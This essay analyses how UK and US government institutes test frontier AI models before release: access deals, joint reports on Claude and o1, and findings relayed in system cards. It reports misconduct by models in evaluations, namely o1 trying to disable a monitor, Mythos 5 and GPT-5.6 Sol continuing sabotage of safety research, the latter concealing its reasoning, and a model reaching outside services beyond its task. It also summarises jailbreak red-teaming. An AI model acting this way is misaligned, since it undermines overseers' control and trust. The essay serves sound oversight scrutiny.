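Meta argued that, as an American company, it should have to comply only with American rules. The Bletchley text partly supports this argument. It says governments should make sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. But it also says governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models that companies deploy in their countries, so Meta could not use it to dismiss the British interest entirely.

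Whether anyone broke a promise depends on what the companies said in private. One commenter on the newsletter thought there had probably been a "verbal or handshake agreement", and that the companies had violated its spirit but no specific written commitment. Another suspected there had never been anything beyond the published statement. The first explanation is more plausible, because ministers described the commitments publicly within days and the companies Politico quoted did not dispute them.

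The AI Security Institute itself did not complain in public. In May 2024 it wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. By November, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, it had evaluated 16 models and had worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on testing their most advanced ones. Some of the 16 were already public, so the total does not show how often the companies had kept the promises ministers attributed to them.

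### The American agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

The US memoranda of August 2024 improved on Bletchley in one respect, because each company had signed a document about access to its own models. Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were still not legally binding. They also cover only "major" new models, and a company may have its own view of which models are major. OpenAI later declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". That decision concerned publication, but a company could use the same reasoning to decide which models to send for testing.

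On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the government's AI Action Plan, but nobody has explained publicly which terms changed. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

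Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. That is true only if Meta, which was not among the five participants, is left out. The article also noted that CAISI still had no permanent basis in law.

NIST said that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced models "that remain unreleased". It did not say how many involved unreleased models or who had made them. The total may include tests of models that were already on sale, and several tests of the same model. The disclosure was still important because, by its own account, the US government had studied advanced systems that the public could not use and might never hear about. It might therefore one day be able to say something about those systems that no ordinary user could.

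NIST also said that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI's testers therefore have, at least sometimes, two of the more useful kinds of access. NIST did not mention internal safety reports, weights or reasoning text. It said the agreements were meant to support information-sharing, encourage companies to improve their products, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list informing the public as an aim, although CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements helped CAISI work "in the public interest".

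Other agencies can take part in the tests, mostly through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the US institute chairs. NIST announced the taskforce in November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its first members were the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy (with ten of its national laboratories), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

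The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming in areas such as nuclear security, biology and conventional military capabilities. This gives CAISI, a small centre, help from people who know about weapons and makes its judgement in these areas more credible. It also means that several secretive agencies may have a say in what CAISI can disclose.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

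The date testers receive a model matters a great deal. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. Its head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental", though within days the company had offered the model to all its free users. On 9 April Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether UK AISI took part in testing, according to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

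Google published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a longer document, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. In July an MP or peer asked the government whether Google had kept the promises it made at the May 2024 Seoul AI summit. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", as Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records.

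At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes were involved in testing. The letter asked Google to name its testers in future and give the exact dates of their work.

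Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But the company told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. Most readers of the reply would have assumed that the institute had tested the model before release.

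Google's statement was literally true, and nothing in the Seoul promises, as the letter's supporters described them, required it to give the institute early access. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because Google took five months to say that UK AISI had been involved and left the crucial date out of its prepared statement. In April, UK AISI could still find dangerous capabilities, but it was too late to warn Google about them before millions of people had the model.

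### What remains out of view

The institutes' officials have said more about what they would like to see than about what companies refuse to show them. UK AISI's 2024 list reads like a set of requests, and it is unclear how many each company has granted. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers could not examine training data, which made it hard to judge whether a model might have unexpected dangerous abilities. The New York Times found that UK AISI still lacked training details in 2026. METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's risk report, but there is no public record of either institute doing so.

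The British government also declines to say which models its institute has seen. After noticing that Google had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on this because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

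The public therefore depends largely on developers and journalists to learn even whether a test took place. In September 2026, for instance, the press broke the news that Anthropic had skipped pre-launch testing by UK AISI for Mythos 5.1. eWeek pointed out that the institute could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

The agreements are also hard to examine. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reported that the text of the 2024 American memoranda remained undisclosed. It is not a strong source for this claim, but NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements only summarise the agreements. The summaries do not specify whether CAISI may tell the public that a developer sent a weaker version of a model than CAISI had requested, or sent it too late.

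## The joint pre-deployment test reports of 2024

The access that developers gave the institutes in 2024 led to two long public reports. UK AISI and CAISI published the first, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November. They published the second on 18 December, on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The two reports were the institutes' fullest public accounts that year of models they had tested before release. Both list US AISI and UK AISI as authors, because CAISI was then the US AI Safety Institute.

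According to MLex, the two institutes had never shared the results of parallel tests. Anthropic's model card had mentioned UK AISI's June test of the original version, as the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted. In November the institutes published their own account of their tests, including the numbers.

Much stronger models have since replaced both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how much two governments were willing to publish about named American products.

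### How the institutes ran the tests

The reports are joint, but each institute ran its own tests and wrote up its own results. Both institutes compared each new model with models already on sale, which helps show whether it adds to what a criminal can already get. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not on every test. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude.

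In most tests the model worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps. At each step, the testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its previous steps. The model replied with an action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This continued until the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, a program for taking compiled software apart.

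Staff first ran practice tasks, read the transcripts and fixed problems that were limiting the model's performance before running the full set. With o1, they had to repeat the process. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in the December report that OpenAI had given them an early version that made errors when calling tools and formatting its answers. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. The early version also lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public one.

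For hacking tasks, the main score is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. One success is enough because someone who can easily tell whether a break-in has worked can keep trying. The reports express uncertainty as a standard error. In November this was s/√N, where N is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the scores across them. The standard error mainly shows how much the result might have changed if the testers had picked different tasks.

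The table gives the main numerical results, each beside the score of the best comparison model.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude, November | Best comparison | o1, December | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
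| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine-learning tasks | UK AISI | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two cells contain two numbers because the summary of the report gives one figure and the detailed results give another.

### Hacking

CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. Each challenge involves finding a hidden string of characters by breaking into a system or cracking a code. The upgraded Claude solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 26.5%, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so it was practically level with its predecessor and o1-preview.

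A month later, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best of the other models solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any of the others had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one. The standard errors are about eight percentage points for each model, so o1's lead might disappear on a different set of 40. No model in either report solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

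UK AISI used 47 challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts had written the other 32 privately, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. At the apprentice level, Claude solved five of 14 tasks (36%) and its predecessor solved four (29%). By the report's formula, the standard error on Claude's score is about 13 percentage points, so a gap of one task means very little.

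UK AISI's staff also helped Claude with tasks it had failed to see how much help it needed. On one task, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one. On another, staff gave it the right strategy and skeleton code, and it still couldn't write a working attack. I think these few trials are better evidence than the percentages because they show what a human attacker would still have had to supply.

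On UK AISI's easier tasks, o1 did worse than Claude. Its score at the apprentice level is unclear because the summary gives 46%, while the detailed results and the accompanying post, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, give 36%. By December there were 13 tasks at this level. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

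CAISI found o1 the best of the five models at hacking, whereas UK AISI found it no better than Claude and possibly worse. The tasks were different and the samples small, so both findings could be correct. But a reader who saw only one institute's results would have thought them more certain than they were.

UK AISI also disclosed that o1-preview, which was already on sale, could warn a user that a technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same.

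### Biology

CAISI's biology results come from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. CAISI used 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories and compared the models with PhD-level experts. Claude did clearly worse than the experts on questions about cloning workflows, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on data tables. With access to Python and some standard biology software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

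The results for o1 were similar, although it fell slightly short of the experts on sequences. On the cloning questions, it matched the experts when CAISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. CAISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some questions right by elimination. Several of o1's wrong answers were off by only one.

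None of these questions tested knowledge of biological weapons. In December, CAISI said it was uncertain how o1's abilities in biology might translate into real-world risks.

UK AISI had biology findings on both models, and both reports contain the same sentence about them: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." The institute gave no reason. A score or a one-line verdict would usually reveal much less than the test questions, which might have been dangerous to publish. Without either, readers could not tell whether the findings were alarming. UK AISI withheld its findings both times, which looks more like a general policy than a reaction to something it found in one model.

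### Software and AI development

Each institute measured how well the models could help build other AI systems. CAISI gave them small machine-learning problems, most with working code to start from, and scored the improvement from 0% (none) to 100% (the best human result). Claude averaged 57% and o1 averaged 48%. UK AISI's machine-learning tasks would take an expert one to six hours, and a result had to score above 80% to count as a success. Claude succeeded 5% of the time in November, and o1 succeeded 2% of the time in December. A model can often improve a program somewhat and still rarely finish a long job well, so the two institutes' results are consistent.

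CAISI's scores also depended on how it ran the test. The upgraded Claude averaged 57% in November but 49% in December, when CAISI ran it again for comparison with o1. By then CAISI had raised the number of attempts per task from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100, and the institutes had switched from a pre-release version of Claude to the public one. Chance could also explain much of the eight-point drop, since the standard errors are six or seven points. The December report refers to nine tasks, but its results table lists eight, and the published average for o1 is the average of those eight.

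On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time and Claude 67%. The faults in the early version of o1 may have contributed to this gap. On one group of tasks that deliberately included broken tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. UK AISI nevertheless called o1's results "fairly strong" for a model with such problems.

### Safeguards

The institutes tested only Claude's safeguards. They used jailbreaks to try to get the model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Most of these jailbreaks were public or slight variations on public ones. UK AISI's requests included a private set asking for help with crime, which it had written in consultation with the Home Office. CAISI used a public set and had an AI model grade each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it would help a wrongdoer. Staff had first adjusted this grader to agree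 with their own scores on 50 sample answers.

Without a jailbreak, 98% of Claude's answers got the lowest score. With each of the four jailbreaks in CAISI's main comparison, at least half scored 4 or 5. UK AISI found that an attack it had developed against the previous Claude also worked unchanged on the new one. It concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. Both institutes added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. They did not publish the attacks.

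The December report has no safeguard tests, perhaps because OpenAI supplied a version of o1 without some of its protections.

### What the institutes vouched for

Both reports begin with a disclaimer from US AISI and UK AISI that the results do not indicate whether a system "is safe or appropriate for release". The results are preliminary, cover a narrow set of subjects and concern a pre-release version, and a later version might behave differently. The December report has a stronger disclaimer, which "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1", including the one the public was about to use.

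Subject to these limits, the reports have most of what an attestation needs. Their claims are precise, the testers had access before the public did, and the reports describe the methods in unusual detail, including the full instructions for CAISI's grader. UK AISI admitted that it ran Claude on some tasks fewer times than it intended, and that it might have counted some technical failures against the model. The institutes signed the text, but did not say in either report whether the company saw a draft or could ask for changes.

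Much of the reports' content is measurement, and because CAISI's question sets are public, outsiders could roughly repeat its tests once Claude was on sale. The institutes vouched only that they had tested these models before release, that the pre-release versions had performed as described, and that the companies had received the initial findings in time.

An appendix to the Claude report states that CAISI's grader was a non-public "helpful only" version of the new Claude, so the American institute had access to such a model in 2024. The report doesn't mention the institute using it for the hacking or biology tests.

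Neither institute endorsed the developers' conclusions about risk. Anthropic had decided that Claude did not need the next tier of precautions in its safety framework, and OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk overall. The reports mention neither judgement.

### What the reports left out

The reports acknowledge some of their omissions. UK AISI listed nine kinds of hacking skill and said it had not assessed three of them for either model, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It also said it had not had time to find the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Neither report gives the number of days the testers had, so readers cannot judge how much the lack of time affected the results.

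The o1 report also omits the opinions of experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who read transcripts of the hacking tests and assessed how realistic the challenges were and what the models might manage in real operations. The methods section describes this review but not the experts' conclusions. Those conclusions would probably have been more useful to the public than another percentage, and they are the sort of judgement that only a government could easily obtain.

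The reports also do not cover chemical or nuclear weapons, or whether the models would deceive their users. They do not describe any changes Anthropic or OpenAI made after hearing the findings.

### Comparison with the developers' own reports

Readers learned a good deal about Claude from the institutes that Anthropic had not told them. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, its system card for the release, mentions the joint tests but not their results. It describes the company's own tests for biological, hacking and autonomy risks and says the model had improved in all these areas, but gives no scores from those tests. The institutes supplied numbers and also compared Claude with o1-preview, which Anthropic had left out of its tables, saying that a model with so much extra thinking time was hard to compare fairly.

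The difference was greatest on safeguards. Anthropic reported that the new Claude correctly refused 89.2% of a set of toxic requests, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, while wrongly refusing about half as many harmless ones. Anthropic's red team found overall rates of harm similar to or slightly lower than before. Those figures are compatible with the institutes' findings, since most users don't attempt jailbreaks. But Anthropic's document did not include how often known jailbreaks worked.

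The comparison is less favourable to the institutes for o1. In the system card published on the day of release, OpenAI (2024) says that the institutes had tested a version of the model and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". OpenAI also summarises findings from two private testers, METR and Apollo Research. Apollo reported, for example, that o1 sometimes tried to disable what it took to be a monitoring system when researchers had told it to pursue a goal at all costs. OpenAI was evidently willing to publish unflattering findings from outsiders. The institutes may not have finished their analysis by then, or may have preferred to publish it themselves.

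The institutes reported evidence, missing from OpenAI's card, that o1's hacking ability might have advanced. OpenAI had found o1 about as good as o1-preview or worse, and rated the risk as low. In its tests, o1 solved 13% of professional-level challenges, against 16% for o1-preview. CAISI found o1 ahead by 45% to 35%. The two used different challenges, different versions of o1 and different limits on the number of steps, so neither result refutes the other.

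OpenAI disclosed much more about biology than the institutes did. It asked 46 experts to compare its models' answers to questions about biological threats with answers written by other experts. They judged the answers from a version of o1 without safety training more accurate 75% of the time. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable a novice to make one. CAISI's multiple-choice results contain nothing close to that admission, and UK AISI, which might have been able to confirm or dispute it, published nothing on the subject.

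### Whether the reports came too late

The Claude report came out 28 days after the model, and the o1 report 13 days after. By then the companies had made their release decisions and the public was using both models. If pre-deployment testing is meant to catch dangers before people are exposed to them, a report published weeks after release can look like a formality.

NIST stated that the institutes shared their findings on Claude with Anthropic before the model's release, and US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had done the same with OpenAI for o1. By these accounts, the developers had the findings while they could still change the models or hold them back.

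This is a good defence of the testing, but a weaker one of the reports as a service to the public. Readers have to trust that the companies took the findings seriously, because it gives no example of their doing so. Anthropic knew before the launch that known jailbreaks worked on Claude, and went ahead. The report doesn't show whether it strengthened something first, or reasoned that rival models had the same weakness and that this one was not capable enough to be very dangerous.

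The institutes could probably have published something sooner. OpenAI's card shows that an outside tester's main findings can appear on the day of release, and a page or two from each institute would have been enough until the full report was ready. But publishing faster can lead to errors. The o1 report came out in half the time and contained conflicting figures.

The delay probably did little harm. Both models stayed on sale long after the reports appeared, so customers could still use the information, and neither report revealed an ability that would have justified stopping a launch. Four weeks of public silence about a more dangerous model could matter a great deal, and neither report includes a promise to publish faster in such a case.

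### Whether any joint report followed

There is no known later joint report by the two institutes on a named, closed American model. One could exist, since there is no complete public list of their joint work. The AI Security Institute's posts for the summer of 2026 include a joint assessment, but of a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the parameters (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

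The two reports of 2024 therefore seem to have been an exception, at least for closed American models. A year later, UK AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until then it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies".

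## Safeguard testing disclosed jointly with developers since 2025

Since the joint reports of 2024, much of what the public knows about the institutes' tests of closed American models has come secondhand, from blog posts and system cards whose contents the developer decides.

### The accounts of September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. Anthropic's post describes both institutes' tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks.

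| | OpenAI on CAISI | OpenAI on UK AISI | Anthropic on both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers received | Early access to the product | Prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policies, the monitor's reasoning, and tests with some protections off | Early filters, models with and without protection, design details, known weaknesses, and the filters' scores |
| Weaknesses | Two | More than a dozen reports | Five examples, no total |
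| General kind | Flaws that could give an attacker control of the agent's session | Universal jailbreaks, and settings that let harmful content escape checks | Ways to mislead the filters or disguise harmful content |
| Repairs | Within one business day | Several kinds of fix, no times | Patches and a redesign, no times |
| Left unsaid | Whether anyone had exploited the flaws | How many reports led to a fix | Which institute found what |

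The most precise account describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which CAISI studied before release and then attacked after release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, so customers could already use the product when CAISI found two flaws in it. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to take over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then found a way that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

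OpenAI risked little by telling that story, since it reflects well on both the tester and the company, and the flaws no longer existed by then. The story also changed as others repeated it, and in CyberScoop's version OpenAI's own engineers were the ones who first dismissed the flaws as unexploitable. OpenAI's version is more likely to be right because the company worked directly with CAISI, but CAISI has not published an account that readers could check it against.

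UK AISI's project with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. OpenAI writes that it "triaged" more than a dozen reports from the institute, and that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further classifier training. This wording does not make clear whether OpenAI fixed every weakness.

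OpenAI then reports that, in "UK AISI's view", the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off its banning system for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. The passage is favourable to OpenAI, but it also implies that UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks late in the project.

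Anthropic gives more detail on what it shared and less on what happened. It says government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, so at least some were in products already on the market. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards fundamentally instead of patching the single fault. The testers had recently used an automated system to find another, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the post. The company doesn't say which weaknesses CAISI found and which UK AISI found.

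### What the institutes said themselves

Both institutes responded publicly, but neither repeated any of the findings. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* dates UK AISI's post to 13 September. The post directed readers to the companies' websites, but it did confirm that both companies had provided the "in-depth model access necessary to carry out this work", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

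NIST published CAISI's statement twelve days later, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). According to the statement, the companies' posts describe "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". CAISI goes further than UK AISI here by accepting the companies' claim that its work led to improvements. NIST adds that CAISI completed the evaluations in partnership with UK AISI, although OpenAI describes two separate projects with different subjects. The institutes may have helped each other in ways that OpenAI left out.

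UK AISI has publicly vouched for the access, and CAISI for the improvements. The figures (two flaws, more than a dozen reports, one business day) come only from OpenAI, though it is mildly reassuring that both institutes directed readers to its post.

### Findings in system cards

System cards come out with each major model, so they give outsiders a more regular way to learn what an institute found than blog posts about past cooperation, which companies publish when they choose. OpenAI's card for o1 omitted the institutes' results, and the cards published since then vary a great deal.

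| Document | Names UK AISI? | Gives its results? | Whose wording? | Adverse findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | No | None a reader can identify | Google's | None a reader can identify |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | No | None a reader can identify | Google's | None a reader can identify |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | UK AISI's, as printed by Anthropic | Yes |
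| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's | Yes |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a single model in two forms. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. In several places, Anthropic explains what it gave UK AISI and then prints what the institute wrote. The model's name is in square brackets throughout these passages, presumably because Anthropic replaced a code name.

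One of the passages concerns Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. UK AISI described the results as interim, from a "compressed testing window", and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models' safeguards.

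In its own summary in the same document, Anthropic calls breaking these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI's partial success after two or three days does not quite refute this, but few readers would have guessed it from the summary. Readers can compare the two accounts because Anthropic printed the institute's text.

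The card also includes a much more favorable result from an "additional external partner" that it does not name. This partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks. The two results are compatible, since UK AISI developed a new attack and the partner used known ones. If Anthropic had published only one result, readers' impression of the safeguards would have depended greatly on which one.

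UK AISI's most unfavourable finding concerned how Mythos 5 behaved when placed partway through a task. The testers prepared a transcript in which the model had already begun to compromise research on AI safety. Mythos 5 actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 1% for each of two Claude Opus models. It never compromised the research when tested without such a start. UK AISI called the increase "noteworthy" and explained why it might matter, but said it was uncertain what the result meant for real use. A company writing its own summary of the test could easily have kept the zero and the uncertainty and left out the explanation.

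Anthropic does not say whether it printed everything UK AISI sent. The safeguard tests were still running when the card came out. Anthropic corrected the card on 11 and 25 June, and neither list of changes includes a final result, though the company may have reported one elsewhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers nearly the same range of UK AISI's work, but in OpenAI's own words. It reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and that these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing attacks that exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and close the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

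This passage comes late in a very long document. The introduction's list of the six most important things to know includes the claim that safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release, but it omits the jailbreaks. OpenAI says "all findings from this testing were mitigated before launch" about the work of four private red-teaming firms, but says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" UK AISI's jailbreaks. This difference in wording may mean that some of the jailbreaks were still unmitigated at launch, which UK AISI would know, or it may mean nothing.

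When a developer paraphrases an institute's findings, it is hard to tell whose judgment the wording reflects. In the sabotage test that Mythos 5 had done badly on, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage privately and did not disclose it to the user. In OpenAI's card, these results are summarized as "minor indications of covert sabotage continuation", but "minor" could be UK AISI's word or OpenAI's. For METR's tests of the same model, OpenAI states in the card that it wrote the summary and refers readers to METR's full report. It does not refer them to a full report from UK AISI.

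There is some evidence that OpenAI paraphrased UK AISI faithfully. Both companies' cards report results from "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which Mythos 5 completed in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven. In Anthropic's card, UK AISI judges in its own words that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them. OpenAI's card attributes almost the same judgement, with the same qualifications, to UK AISI. It also includes an awkward incident in which the model, given an impossible task, ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

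Readers can check OpenAI's account of the safeguard tests on GPT-5.5, its previous model, against UK AISI's. The contents list of OpenAI's card for the model has a heading for UK AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards, and the institute also published its own evaluation. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied.

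Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned outside testers without naming them, and so did its documents for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out the risks Google tracks, from weapons and hacking to harmful manipulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report and the model card in his newsletter, thezvi, could not understand why Google did not name the testers. He hoped they included government institutes but saw "nothing to verify that". Google had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, as a British parliamentarian pointed out two months later.

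Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* says the company will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it plenty of discretion. Google may have good reasons for protecting some testers' identities, but UK AISI is publicly known, and the company had already named it to answer critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the institute isn't named, readers can't attribute any result to it or ask it about the result.

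### Why CAISI is missing from the cards

In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI "and none from CAISI". This is right about GPT-5.6, whose card never mentions CAISI. The contents list of Anthropic's card has four headings for UK AISI and none for CAISI, so the card could mention a finding by the American institute only in passing. Even if the unnamed partner were CAISI, that would not contradict Transformer's claim, because the partner reported no weakness.

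"Multiple" is slightly overstated for Anthropic's card, in which UK AISI describes one jailbreak that it extended in stages, but there is still a real contrast between the institutes.

Transformer also suggests that UK AISI has been more adept, "routinely finding vulnerabilities other government agencies overlook". The cards are weak evidence for this because they show only what companies published, and CAISI may have found weaknesses that never appeared in them. A year earlier, OpenAI had credited CAISI with finding two serious flaws and an inventive way to exploit them. Anthropic still lists CAISI among the outside organisations that have tested its models.

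Timing may explain part of the gap. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before export controls took it offline, which might have been too late for a card published on 9 June. CAISI is also much smaller than its counterpart, and the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that same month. It is not known whether this also discouraged companies from relaying CAISI's findings, but a company negotiating with the White House over a release would have had reason to be careful about doing so.

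American companies told the public what a British institute had found in their products, but the public learned almost nothing about what US government testers had found.

### Would an institute contradict a false account?

The usual defence of relayed findings is that the institute could expose a lie. If OpenAI had written that UK AISI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the testers would have known this was false and could have said so. OpenAI would have foreseen the embarrassment and avoided the claim. So when a company names an institute, reports a specific result and meets no objection, readers have some reason to believe the result.

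Much of this argument is sound. Staff who spent weeks attacking a model will probably read what its maker says about them, and they can easily spot a false number. The argument also explains why naming the testers matters. A company that credits only "external testers" runs little risk of contradiction, because it hasn't misquoted any particular tester.

Public correction works less well for vague statements. UK AISI could hardly issue a denial just because OpenAI wrote "substantially" where it would have written "somewhat". Public correction does not work for omissions. If OpenAI had dropped its passage on universal jailbreaks, the card would have contained no false sentence for UK AISI to correct.

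A company has no obvious motive to invent a weakness in its own product, so a reader can believe that UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round even if the institute was forbidden to comment. The credibility of favourable claims, such as the claim of stronger safeguards in September 2025, depends more on somebody being able to object.

The inference therefore depends crucially on the institute being free to speak, which is doubtful in general and very doubtful for CAISI. A body that is not allowed to publish its own assessments is unlikely to be free to dispute a company's. Since June 2026, readers have been able to learn almost nothing from CAISI's silence about a system card, because it would probably have been silent whether or not it agreed with the card.

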